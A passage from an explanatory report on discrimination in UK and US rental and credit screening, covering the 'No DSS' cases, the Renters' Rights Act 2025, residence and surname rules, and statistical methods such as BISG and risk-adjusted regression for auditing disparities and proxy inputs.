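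The York ruling carries limited weight because the agents had already dropped the policy and agreed to the declaration, as Garden Court Chambers' *"No DSS" policy declared unlawful by Court* reports. They paid £3,500 in damages and did not try to justify the ban. A Birmingham case in September 2020 was the first to go to a contested trial, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Claimant victorious in first No DSS trial*. The court ruled for Stephen Tyler, a wheelchair user who had become homeless after asking his landlord for adaptations. *Judgement from Shelter's second No DSS court win*, by the Shelter solicitor Arnall, describes how an estate agent then barred him from viewing homes purely because he received housing benefit.

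Neither ruling bound other courts, and Nearly Legal noted that a landlord might still have a defence if the mortgage forbade letting to claimants. The Renters' Rights Act 2025 removed that defence in England on May 1, 2026 by cancelling such mortgage terms. The government's guidance for councils, *Rental discrimination under the Renters' Rights Act 2025*, explains that landlords may have a good reason to exclude children from a particular home, such as an unsafe building, but that this exception doesn't apply to benefit claimants. Landlords can exclude claimants only under an insurance contract signed before May 1, and only until that contract ends or renews.

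The Act also protects people who receive the State Pension. This partly fills a gap in the Equality Act, which does not stop landlords from turning renters away because of their age.

Landlords can still set a minimum income, but they have to count benefits in full. If a landlord requires £2,500 a month, an applicant with £1,400 in wages and £1,200 in benefits passes with £2,600. If the referencing firm counts only her wages, she fails by £1,100. The guidance gives a very similar example of a breach, in which a landlord who doesn't want benefit claimants sends the application to a firm that ignores benefit income.

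The guidance also counts a referencing service acting for a landlord as a landlord, and it allows councils to penalise anyone who consented to a breach, knew about it or caused it by neglect. CoreLogic was not held liable in the US because the landlord made decisions after the software had run. An English council need not choose between the landlord and the referencing service, because it can penalise several people for one breach.

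The ban covers only steps that a landlord or agent intends to make a claimant less likely to get the tenancy. A referencing model that had no data on benefits but marked applicants down for a low bank balance might reject many claimants without anyone intending it. A rejected applicant would then have to rely on the Equality Act, with statistics like those from York. The same would apply if a landlord required every tenant to have a guarantor earning £40,000 a year. When a reader of Nearly Legal suggested that such rules would replace "No DSS", the solicitor Giles Peaker, who wrote the post, answered that any blanket policy with a disproportionate effect on women or disabled people would face the same objection.

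### Length of residence

A rule that rewards length of service can preserve the effects of an earlier exclusion. The Supreme Court considered such a rule in the case of Mr Naeem, an imam, which it decided together with *Essop*. Prison chaplains' pay rose with each year of service, and the Prison Service had employed no Muslim chaplains on a salary until 2002. In 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average and Christian chaplains £33,811. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found no discrimination because it compared only chaplains hired since 2002, among whom there was no gap. The Supreme Court compared all the chaplains, but Mr Naeem still lost because a tribunal had found that the pay scheme was justified while the Prison Service was shortening the pay scale.

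Hillingdon, a borough in west London, gave priority for social housing to people who had lived there for ten years. The council put people who fell short in Band D, a low-priority group, even if the law entitled them to some preference (Nearly Legal, *But, it’s a long, long while…*, 2019). Irish Travellers challenged the rule in the High Court and won. The judge criticised the "paucity and inadequacy" of the council's evidence (quoted in Monckton Chambers, *High Court holds that 10 year residence requirement for social housing is unlawful*). Yilmaz Gullu, a Kurdish refugee, brought a similar case and lost. The Court of Appeal heard the two cases together in 2019.

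Hillingdon treated Gullu exactly as it would treat a British person who had recently moved to the borough, so he had no complaint if one compared individuals. According to Local Government Lawyer, Lord Justice Lewison said that comparing individuals would be right in a case of direct discrimination, but that in an indirect case the court has to compare groups. Both sides accepted that Irish Travellers found it harder than others to meet the ten-year condition. Lewison then asked whether the same was true of people who weren't UK nationals, and Gullu won his appeal.

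The court held that the rule was unlawful unless Hillingdon could justify it, which it had not yet done. The council argued that other parts of its scheme made up for the harm, but it could not show how changing the rule would compromise its aim of rewarding people with a local connection, according to Inside Housing. Hillingdon lost because it hadn't shown that there was no less harmful alternative. The ruling didn't forbid residence rules, and a council with better evidence or suitable exemptions might defend one.

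Claims of discrimination in housing allocation can still fail before the court considers justification. In a 2025 case that Casemine summarises, the Court of Appeal held that the claimant's evidence was too weak to shift the burden of proof, because it concerned the suitability of accommodation for homeless people and didn't prove that the allocation of long-term social housing had discriminatory results.

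### Surnames and the electoral register

Pontins, a chain of British holiday parks, kept a list of Irish surnames on its intranet under the heading "undesirable guests" and told staff to refuse bookings from anyone with one. Staff also listened for Irish accents on the phone. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act, investigated practices between 2013 and 2018 and found 11 unlawful acts against Irish Travellers (EHRC, *Pontins apologise for race discrimination, as equality watchdog announces action plan*, 2024). Travellers' Times' *It’s not just Pontins though* (2024) reports that staff also used Google Maps to check whether callers lived in or near a caravan park.

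Pontins' list of surnames included O'Brien and O'Reilly, which many people who aren't Travellers share, so the match was much looser than in *James*. The EHRC still classed the surname and accent practices as direct race discrimination, according to the law firm CMS's *Discrimination in the provision of goods and services*. The deciding factor was that Pontins used the names to find and exclude Travellers. An inexact proxy is therefore enough for direct discrimination if someone adopts it for that purpose.

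Pontins also required guests to appear on the electoral register. The EHRC concluded that this was a disguised way of excluding Travellers. It added that even a company that checked the register only to confirm names and addresses would be discriminating indirectly, because Romany people and Irish Travellers are less likely to be on it. Pontins called the check "industry standard". The EHRC told the whole holiday sector to drop it and accept various kinds of identification on arrival instead. The day after the report came out, Travellers' Times found a similar clause in the terms of a rival, Butlin's, which said it was reviewing them.

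Pontins was letting holiday accommodation, not homes, but the reasoning about the electoral register could apply much more widely. British lenders also use the register to confirm where applicants live. Their need to prevent identity fraud gives them a stronger justification than a holiday park has, but they would still have to explain why a council tax bill or a bank statement wouldn't do.

In February 2026 the EHRC announced that it had ended its five-year enforcement action against Pontins because the company had made the required changes. The next month, The Traveller Movement's *Reopened Investigation Reaffirms Unlawful Discrimination Against Romani Gypsies and Irish Travellers* (2026) reported that the regulator had reopened the investigation and reaffirmed its findings.

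### Immigration papers

Landlords in England have to check that adult tenants have the right to rent, and they risk a penalty if they let to someone without it. The checks mostly disadvantage people who have the right but can't prove it quickly. A British passport takes a minute to inspect, but other applicants may need an online check, such as the EU citizens whose digital status Meers examined. A landlord with several applicants can avoid extra work and risk by choosing the one with the passport.

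The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the Right to Rent scheme as a breach of human rights, and the High Court agreed in 2019. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the scheme's immigration checks led some landlords to discriminate against people without British passports, especially if they also lacked British-sounding names, but it upheld the scheme as a justified way to enforce immigration policy. The scheme remains in force, and a code applies to checks made from October 1, 2026.

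That ruling was about the government's scheme, and a landlord who discriminates while following the scheme can still be liable. The Equality Act's definition of race includes nationality. Many British citizens have no passport, so a preference for passports is an inexact proxy for nationality and would probably count as indirect discrimination. The landlord would have to argue that avoiding a slower check was proportionate, which seems difficult when the government provides a way to do it. A landlord who judged applicants by their names could not use this defence.

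### What the regulators can do

The EHRC can investigate a company, issue an unlawful act notice, require an action plan and ask a court for an injunction. It can also support an individual's case. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that the commission has strong powers to gather evidence and can examine the data behind a system that seems to discriminate (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). She said the problem was capacity. The commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. The EHRC has also said it can't regulate AI as it would like, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*.

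Stephenson's examples of harmful systems came from outside housing and credit. They included police facial recognition, a government check on child benefit claims and Uber Eats software that stopped a driver from logging in because it didn't recognise his face. The commission paid for the driver's case, which he couldn't have afforded.

Proxies in a scoring model would be harder to find than the discrimination in the housing cases above. The York agents put their policy in an email, Hillingdon published its rule, and a whistleblower helped to expose Pontins, though that case still took years to resolve. A tenant or borrower with a low score has no email or list to show anyone, and may not suspect that the score has anything to do with race or disability.

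The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is better placed to examine lenders. It can demand data from them, fine them and make them compensate customers. Since 2023 its Consumer Duty has required firms to monitor whether particular groups of customers get worse outcomes. The FCA's research on mortgage prices shows that it can compare borrowers by ethnicity and health. But it doesn't enforce the Equality Act, so a lender could satisfy the FCA and still face a discrimination claim. Its authority over a referencing firm may depend on whether the firm also sells insurance or credit information.

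The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) covers both lenders and referencing firms, because they all process personal data. Its director William Malcolm told the same committee that the Data (Use and Access) Act will let it compel witnesses and require a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense. The ICO could then examine how a referencing product works without a trial like CoreLogic's. It cannot veto new systems, although companies must consult it about some high-risk uses of data. Malcolm also warned that using less data can create more bias, which is a difficulty for the ICO because it normally tells companies to collect as little as possible.

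Councils enforce the Renters' Rights Act. They can request information, enter business premises and impose a penalty of up to £7,000 for discrimination against benefit claimants or families. They can add up to £7,000 if the discrimination continues for over 28 days after a final notice, and a further penalty if the landlord repeats it within five years. Guidance suggests starting at £6,000, according to Cornerstone Barristers' *Rental discrimination under the Renters’ Rights Act 2025*, and NRLA notes that councils keep the money for further enforcement. Councils can't impose these penalties for race or disability discrimination, and the guidance refers those cases to an advice service. A council could ask a referencing firm for its income calculation and see whether it left out benefits. If the firm produced only a score from a model, the council would need to know how the model treated people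 on benefits, which the applicant's own file wouldn't show.

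## Measuring disparities when applicants' traits are not recorded

To find out whether a score or a postcode rule turns away Black applicants at a higher rate, an auditor has to know which applicants are Black. Most screeners don't record race, so auditors estimate it from names and addresses, and the size of the disparity they report can depend heavily on the method they use.

### Why the data are missing

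Regulation B, the federal credit rule, forbids US lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is mortgages, for which lenders have to report race. The CFPB's 2026 changes to the rule did not lift the ban.

Lenders may also collect the data to test their own compliance, if they tell applicants that answering is voluntary. Few do, according to Kumar and colleagues, who cite a suggestion that lenders fear the results would support claims of bias. In 2003 the Federal Reserve, which wrote the rules at the time, rejected a proposal to lift the ban. It argued that lenders might use the data to discriminate, and that those who chose to collect it would do so inconsistently. The second argument supports a uniform requirement better than it supports a ban, but banks strongly opposed a requirement.

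Private landlords have no duty to report applicants' race, and a landlord who asked about it would give any applicant he refused evidence for a discrimination claim. UK data protection law allows firms to process data on ethnic origin only on certain grounds, which can include monitoring equal treatment.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed. It starts with the racial make-up of everyone in the country who has the applicant's surname, then adjusts it for where the applicant lives:

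P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) ÷ the sum of that product over all groups

Suppose that 50% of people with an applicant's surname are Black, 45% are White and 5% belong to other groups. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 6 of every million Black Americans, 2 of every million White Americans and 2 of every million others.

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
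| Probability from the surname | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Residents per million of the group | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Product | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product divided by the total of 4.0 | 0.75 | 0.225 | 0.025 |

The address raises the probability that the applicant is Black from 0.50 to 0.75 because the neighbourhood holds a larger share of the Black population than of the White population. The calculation compares these shares rather than the numbers of residents because the surname figures already reflect the size of each group. The neighbourhood may still have more White residents than Black ones, since there are over four times as many White Americans as Black Americans.

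The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that this may not hold, because relatives with the same surname often live near one another. The method also covers only race and ethnicity. A surname and an address are very weak evidence of whether someone is disabled.

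### From probabilities to an approval gap

Suppose four applicants have estimated probabilities of being Black of 0.9, 0.75, 0.4 and 0.1, and the lender refuses only the first. There are two common ways to estimate the adverse impact ratio.

Weighting splits each applicant between the groups. The refused applicant counts as 0.9 of a Black applicant and 0.1 of a non-Black applicant. The weighted totals are 2.15 Black applicants, of whom the lender approved 1.25 (58%), and 1.85 others, of whom it approved 1.75 (95%). The ratio of the Black approval rate to the other group's is about 0.61.

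Classification gives each person one label. With a cut-off of 0.5, the first two applicants are labelled Black and the other two are not. The lender approved one of the first pair and both of the second, so the ratio of approval rates is 0.50. With a cut-off of 0.8, the middle two applicants drop out because neither label is likely enough. That leaves one applicant labelled Black, whom the lender refused, and one labelled not Black, whom it approved, so the ratio is zero.

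A larger sample would make these figures less erratic, but it wouldn't make the methods agree. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows why with an invented city of two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who knows only the applicants' addresses and uses a cut-off of 0.5 labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B. The first two lending policies below are from the paper, and the third swaps the groups in the second. The figures below are A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

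| Lending policy | True gap | Classification | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: approve 70% of A and 80% of B. Poor area: 20% and 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Rich area: approve 80% of A and 70% of B. Poor area: 30% and 20% | 30 | 54 | 22 |

Classification overstates the gap in all three cases because it counts successful B applicants in the rich area as A, and unsuccessful A applicants in the poor area as B. Weighting gives the exact gap when the lender treats neighbours alike. Weighting overstates the gap when B applicants do better than their A neighbours, and understates it when they do worse.

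Real mortgages resembled the third policy. Chen and colleagues used census tracts alone to estimate applicants' race in about 17 million US applications from 2011 and 2012 for which they already knew it. Classification overstated the gaps between White and minority applicants, while weighting understated them. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 made classification worse. The share of applicants without a label rose from 6.5% to 63%, and the Black and Hispanic applicants who still had one lived in heavily segregated areas, where approval rates were lower.

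Weighting can also understate gaps when surnames are available. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) reports that earlier researchers studying small-business loan applications found a gap of 1.4 points with weighted BISG and 2.3 points when they estimated race from photographs.

Xin and colleagues studied the effect of using estimated race labels in a regression. They used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, along with the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of each voter's age and sex in the same zip code. Their version of the method also used first names. About 74% of the people it labelled Black were Black, but it labelled almost a third of all Black voters White.

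Premiums for Black voters were $2.66 a month higher than for White voters by self-reported race, and $3.42 higher by estimated race. The estimate overstated the gap because its errors followed geography, as premiums did, which more than offset the shrinkage that random errors would have caused. For Hispanic voters, the estimated gap was slightly too small ($3.32 instead of $3.55). Controlling for age, sex and the area's income, poverty and unemployment didn't remove the error for Black voters, whose gap was $2.27 by estimated race and $1.74 by reported race.

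### Newer estimators and what they assume

Researchers have since proposed methods that avoid the bias of weighting, but these methods require their own assumption. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have a 0.75 probability of being Black, and the lender approves 650 of them. Another 1,000 each have a 0.25 probability of being Black, and the lender approves 750.

| What the analyst assumes | Black approval rate | Others' approval rate | Adverse impact ratio |
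|---|---|---|---|
| Within each set, the lender approves Black applicants and others equally often | 67.5% | 72.5% | 0.93 |
| Surname and address are related to approval only through race | 60% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Nothing | 40% to 90% | 100% to 50% | 0.40 to 1.80 |

The first row is weighting. The second amounts to drawing a straight line through the two approval rates, 75% at a probability of 0.25 and 65% at 0.75, and extending it to 0 and 1. Fisher and colleagues do this with ordinary regression. BIRDiE, a related method by McCartan and colleagues, uses surnames in a similar way but can allow for differences between places. It assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, surname is unrelated to the outcome. *ℓBISG* (2026) calls this assumption often more credible than the one behind weighting. That seems right for surnames, since a lender has little reason to treat a Black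 applicant called Washington differently from one called Smith.

Using addresses to estimate race is harder to defend. A lender that refuses a flagged postcode treats people of the same race differently depending on where they live, which breaks an assumption behind Fisher and colleagues' regression. In their simulations, when living in one area changed the chance of approval by around 30 percentage points regardless of race, the regression did worse than older methods. They suggest using surnames alone in such cases, although this makes the estimates vary more. Auditors looking for a geographic proxy should therefore be wary of any method that assumes geography has no effect of its own.

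Fisher and colleagues, who are affiliated with the company Stratyfy, tested their approach on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The true adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87. Weighting had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points, always toward parity, so it could make 0.87 look like 0.97. Regression with a second correction reduced the error to 2.2 points. Standard BISG starts from the makeup of the general population, which was 45% Hispanic, but only 17% of applicants were Hispanic, so the researchers adjusted the starting figures to account for applicants' incomes.

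That is a large improvement, but the mortgage data contain no surnames. Fisher and colleagues generated them at random from each applicant's race, which guaranteed that surnames had no other link with approval. The test shows how well the method works when its main assumption about surnames holds.

The last row of the table uses the method of Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, which finds every disparity consistent with the data. The first 1,000 applicants include 750 Black people, and the lender approved 650 of the 1,000, so it approved between 400 and 650 Black applicants. In the second set, it approved between 0 and 250. Across both sets, it approved between 400 and 900 of the 1,000 Black applicants. More applicants wouldn't narrow the range, because the data don't link each person's race to the decision.

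When Kallus and colleagues applied this method to US mortgages, using county and income to predict race, the ranges were wide, and all of them contained both the true gap and zero. Surnames and census tracts are better predictors, so a BISG audit would have narrower ranges. In a separate study of drug doses, where genetic data predicted race very well, some ranges excluded zero. The method is most useful as a check on other methods, since an auditor whose conclusion depends on one point in a wide range is relying mostly on an assumption.

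### The Ally settlement

The biggest public fight over BISG concerned car loans. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) against Ally, a large lender that financed loans through some 12,000 car dealers, followed a joint investigation with the Justice Department into higher prices for minority borrowers. Car lenders generally can't record race, so the agencies had to estimate it. The CFPB said more than 235,000 minority borrowers had been harmed, and Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and $18 million in penalties.

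*The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), a critique by the consultancy Edgeworth Economics, describes how the bureau estimated the number of minority borrowers by adding up probabilities. A loan to a Ms Smith in one Washington, D.C., neighbourhood would have counted as 0.747 of a White borrower and 0.204 of a Black one. The bureau therefore never needed to decide which borrowers were Black, and its total of 235,000 was an estimate rather than a count of people known to belong to minorities.

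Ally said it didn't believe there was measurable discrimination by its dealers. The dealers' trade association objected that the CFPB "continues to withhold the secret methodology" (quoted in American Banker, *CFPB, DOJ Using Force to Change Auto Lending Industry*). The CFPB published its method in the summer of 2014, after the settlement. According to *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021), two consultants, Baines and Courchane, then tried and failed to reproduce the measure from the published code.

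Their study, commissioned by a finance industry association, tested BISG on mortgages, where race is on record. The trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported that, at an 80% cut-off, the method correctly identified African Americans less than 25% of the time, and that it inflated the gap in interest payments by 87%. The first figure probably means that the method found fewer than a quarter of Black borrowers at that cut-off. It is unlikely to mean that most of the people labelled Black were not Black, because the labels were much more accurate in North Carolina.

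The problems with using a cut-off have little bearing on Ally, because the bureau added up probabilities instead. In the bureau's own test, this overcounted Hispanic applicants by only 4%, according to Rata Associates' *BISG Proxy Methodology* (2026). But the method can count the right number of Hispanic borrowers and still attribute the wrong loans to them, which can make the estimated price gap inaccurate. The 87% figure is the more serious criticism, though it may overstate the problem for car loans. BISG relies on data about the general population, and mortgage applicants are better off than that population, while car buyers are probably more typical of it.

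Ally settled, so no court ruled on the method. In May 2018 the president signed a congressional resolution disapproving the bureau's guidance on car lending. Evidence since then supports the critics' claim that BISG can mislead, but not their claim that it always exaggerates disparities.

### Inferring ethnicity from names in the UK

British firms can use the same idea. Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues describe "proxying" a trait, which means using a statistical model to predict it from something like a person's name. A name model would probably work well for British people of South Asian or Chinese descent, but it would do worse for those of Caribbean descent, many of whom share surnames with White British people. Pontins' list of Irish surnames would be a similarly poor way to count Irish Travellers in an audit.

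Other countries may also lack the large tables of surnames by race that the US Census Bureau publishes. *ℓBISG* instead needs only lists of names typical of each group. It performed as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and its developers also used it to predict religious sect in Lebanon.

If a firm can neither collect nor estimate a trait, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues suggest that firms across the industry share what they know about which inputs tend to correlate with it, and that people review a model's variables for likely bias. Either step might have caught the college default rate in Earnest's model, but neither could have shown how large its effect was.

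### Which differences to control for

Even an auditor with perfect data on race has to decide which applicants to compare, and the results of several mortgage studies described earlier depend on that choice. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) describes the two ways to choose wrongly. An auditor whose data leave out payment history, when loan officers consider it, can mistake a difference in payment history between groups for discrimination. Controlling for a factor that is itself a source of discrimination hides real discrimination.

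In *Griggs*, a power company required a high-school diploma for better jobs. The requirement shut out many Black workers and had little to do with performance. The legal scholar Ian Ayres pointed out that comparing only workers with the same education would have reduced the measured racial gap and hidden the effect of the rule the workers were challenging. Controlling for neighbourhood would hide redlining in the same way.

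The earlier postcode example illustrates both errors. In the version where savings explain who misses payments, 70% of group B and 20% of group A live in the flagged postcode, and 60% of B and 10% of A have no savings. Suppose one lender refuses everyone in the postcode and another refuses everyone without savings. The table gives B's refusal rate minus A's, in percentage points.

| Lender's rule | No controls | Controlling for postcode | Controlling for savings | Controlling for both |
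|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the flagged postcode | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Refuse people without savings | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The two lenders look identical without controls, and neither appears to discriminate when the auditor applies every control. To tell which lender responds to risk, the auditor has to control for savings alone, and can't know to do that without first finding out what predicts missed payments.

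Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues favour conditional demographic disparity, which compares how often people in different groups get loans when they are similar in some respect, such as being in work. The measure is easy to explain, but it does not specify which similarities should count.

The economist Gary Becker proposed avoiding controls by comparing repayment rates among the people a lender accepts. If Black borrowers repay more often than White ones, the lender may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how this test can fail. Suppose White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying, Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance, and a lender accepts everyone above 90%. Its Black borrowers repay more often, although it applies the same standard to everyone.

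### Adjusting only for risk

Jung and colleagues' own proposal, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps:

1. Estimate each person's risk from all the available information, including race and possible proxies for it.
2. Compare how often the groups are refused at the same estimated risk, with no other controls.
3. Calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to change the result.

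A postcode then matters only as far as it predicts missed payments. In the example above, the estimated risk would be 14% for anyone without savings and 4% for anyone with them, whatever their postcode. The method would find a gap of 50 points at the first lender and none at the second.

One study tested risk adjustment on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011, comparing officers' decisions to frisk people with the risk that those people had a weapon. Officers frisked 44% of the White people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people. Before any controls, the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the minority groups as for White people, and a regression with every available control cut that to about 1.2. The risk-adjusted gap was substantially larger than 1.2, partly because the estimated chance of carrying a weapon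 was higher for the White people stopped (2.7%) than for the Black people (1.5%). The study also simulated officers who ignored race but followed rules that tracked risk badly, which made the odds of a frisk 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for the minority groups. Risk adjustment correctly recovered this disparity, while the regression with every control found almost none.

The main objection is that the estimated risk may be wrong or biased. An auditor sees repayment only for applicants the lender accepted, and has to assume that refused applicants with the same records would have repaid at similar rates. A loan officer may have refused some of them for a good reason that nobody wrote down. The third step only partly addresses this, because the auditor has to decide which hidden factors are plausible.

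Missing data can also prevent an auditor from comparing applicants with the same estimated risk. If nobody had recorded savings in the postcode example, group would be the best available predictor, and every member of B would have an estimated risk of 10% and every member of A 5%, so no one in A would match anyone in B. With slightly richer data the auditor could make the comparison, but could still mistake part of B's higher refusal rate for a response to risk, when that risk had been inferred from group membership.

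A biased outcome is worse because it can make the results look reassuring. In the earlier rent example, a fifth of the tenants in each group fell behind, but landlords took twice the share of B's late payers to court. An auditor who measured risk by eviction filings would find B twice as risky as A, and would therefore excuse a landlord who refused B's applicants more often. Measuring unpaid rent instead would avoid the error but require payment records from many landlords.

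## Testing which inputs act as proxies

An audit can show that a lender refuses group B more often than risk explains, but to fix the problem the lender has to know which input is responsible. The tests range from simple correlations calculated in a spreadsheet to causal models whose assumptions can't be checked. Nearly all of them require applicants' protected traits or estimates of them.

### One input at a time

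The simplest test is to correlate each input with the protected trait. Sharma cites interviews in which Black and others found that lenders' reviewers often keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs, and that regulators give no concrete guidance on where to draw the lines.

In the postcode example, the flagged postcode has a correlation of 0.50 with group. In the version where savings explain who misses payments, having no savings has a correlation of 0.52, so a reviewer going by correlation would red-list savings, the real cause, before the postcode that stands in for it. This is hard to avoid, because if two groups miss payments at different rates, any input that predicts missed payments accurately will also differ between the groups. The law also protects several traits, and an input could fail the test for any of them.

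Few thorough public studies have run such tests on real credit files. Kumar and colleagues single out the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which combined credit records with race and age from Social Security data. The Board examined 312 inputs and built its own scoring model from 19 of them. Length of credit history correlated strongly with age, since a 22-year-old can't have a 20-year-old account. Some inputs about department-store accounts had correlations above 0.2 with sex but barely predicted repayment. No input in the Board's model had a correlation above 0.1 with race.

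Yet the model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, were 28.3 points lower on average for Black people than for non-Hispanic White people. Assuming Black people made up an eighth of the two groups combined, the score's correlation with race was about 0.3, more than three times that of any single input. Small differences across inputs can add up in the score, and an input's correlation with race can miss differences that don't follow a straight line.

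Sharma used artificial data to show what such averages miss. In each row below, the input is a strong proxy for a group that makes up 20% of the population.

| How the input reveals the group | Highest share of members at any value | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members rises steadily with the input | 89% | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Members cluster in one range of values | 86% | 0.02 | 0.52 |
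| Most people with one rare value are members | 85% | 0.18 | 0.51 |

A reviewer relying on correlation or AUC would probably flag only the first input. Sharma's test, which looks for the single most revealing value, flags all three at a cut-off of 19. He tried the test on artificial data and public income data, not on loan data, so it is unclear how many inputs it would flag in a real credit model.

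### All the inputs together

His test also examines inputs one at a time, so it would miss the combination described earlier, in which each of three unrelated facts is on file for 70% of group B and 20% of group A. A model that predicts group from one of those facts has an AUC of 0.75, and a model that uses all three has an AUC of 0.90.

Training a model to predict the trait from every input catches such combinations, but it would flag almost any lender with a lot of data, whether or not its scoring model uses the trait. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* cites research that inferred people's gender from their browsing history, and a lender with hundreds of facts from a credit file could probably make a good guess at an applicant's age.

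Datta and colleagues wrote algorithms that search a trained model for steps that both track the trait and influence decisions, then remove them. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, adapted the idea to models that add up weighted inputs. In the example, the search could pick out the sum of the three facts even though each fact alone looked harmless. The search handles combinations better than the tests described so far because it ignores information that the model doesn't use. But it requires access to the model and doesn't account for repayment.

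Passing such tests doesn't prove that a model is lawful. Weerts and colleagues, whose two-part test also covers capacity and use, warn that a model could pass and still discriminate directly, for example because of the decision-maker's motives.

### Removing an input

A lender can retrain its model without an input and compare approvals and accuracy before and after. The Federal Reserve Board did this for each input in its model. For most groups, removing any one input changed average scores by a point or less, because the remaining inputs contained much of the same information.

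An input can be a proxy even if removing it barely changes the decisions, because another input may carry the same information. Suppose a lender knows whether an applicant lives in a flagged postcode and also knows their car-insurance premium, which depends only on whether they do. Removing either input alone changes nothing, so someone who tested them separately would clear both.

Watching only the approval gap can also mislead. In the savings version of the example, a lender with an 8% limit refuses the 700 people without savings, 600 from B and 100 from A. Of these 700, 98 would have missed payments. If the lender removes savings from its model, the model uses the postcode instead. The lender then refuses 900 people, 700 from B and 200 from A, of whom 80 would have missed payments. The gap between the groups' refusal rates stays at 50 points, although the lender has replaced a cause with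 a proxy, refused 200 more people and avoided 18 fewer missed payments.

### Dividing up the gap

Another approach calculates how much of the gap comes from each input. In a score that adds up weighted inputs, an input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the groups' averages. The postcode's weight was 2.5 percentage points, and 70% of B and 20% of A live in that postcode, so it accounts for a gap of 1.25 points in average predicted risk. In the savings model, the weight is 10 points and the groups again differ by 50 percentage points, so savings account for a gap of 5 points. The method shows how much each input adds to the gap but can't distinguish a proxy from a cause.

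Before scoring anyone, the Board's model sorted people into three sets: those with few accounts, those with serious past problems and those with clean files. Of the 28.3-point gap between Black and White people, about 17 points came from which set people were in. The other 11 came from differences within the sets, including 7.7 from payment history. A reviewer who checked only the inputs would have missed the sorting rule, which accounted for most of the gap.

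Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues mention newer techniques that measure how much each input influences a model's bias. They caution that the results depend heavily on the firm's customers and the model's other inputs, so a finding about one lender's model may not apply to another's.

### Refitting with the trait included

In Pope and Sydnor's method for addressing proxies, the lender adds the protected trait to the model while fitting it, keeps the resulting weights, and then replaces each applicant's own trait with the population average when making predictions.

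In the original postcode example, the fitted model predicts a rate of 5%, plus 5 points for members of B and nothing for the flagged postcode. Half the borrowers belong to B, so setting the group variable to its average adds 2.5 points to the 5%, giving every applicant a predicted rate of 7.5%. The table compares this result with two variations of the example.

| What affects missed payments | Postcode penalty without group | Postcode penalty with group | Final prediction in the flagged postcode and elsewhere |
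|---|---|---|---|
| Group only | 2.5 points | 0 | 7.5% and 7.5% |
| Postcode only (the main employer closed) | 5 points | 5 points | 10% and 5% |
| Both (group adds 5 points, postcode adds 2) | 4.5 points | 2 points | 8.5% and 6.5% |

In the first row, the lender loses all its ability to rank applicants, and the AUC falls from about 0.55 to 0.50, because the postcode contained no information about risk except through group. With its 8% limit, the lender previously accepted 1,100 applicants, of whom 70 missed payments. It now accepts all 2,000, of whom 150 miss payments. The 900 extra borrowers miss payments 8.9% of the time, which is slightly above the lender's limit.

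If savings explain everything and the model includes them, refitting changes nothing and the AUC stays at 0.66. Refusal rates remain unequal, because the method removes proxies rather than disparities.

In the last row, the postcode still ranks people as well as before, with an AUC of 0.58, whereas banning it would leave the lender unable to rank them better than chance. Pope and Sydnor claim this advantage over banning contentious variables outright. They illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers, not with loan data. However, the lender's 8% cut-off still excludes the whole postcode in that row, although the penalty has fallen by more than half.

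The Federal Reserve Board ran a similar test on its credit model. It fitted the weights once using only non-Hispanic White people, and once using everyone with race included. In both versions, Black people's average score rose by just 0.1 points, and only about 2% of all people moved by 5 points or more. By this test, almost none of the 28.3-point gap came from inputs acting as proxies for race. Kumar and colleagues write that the finding helped to entrench credit scores in lending.

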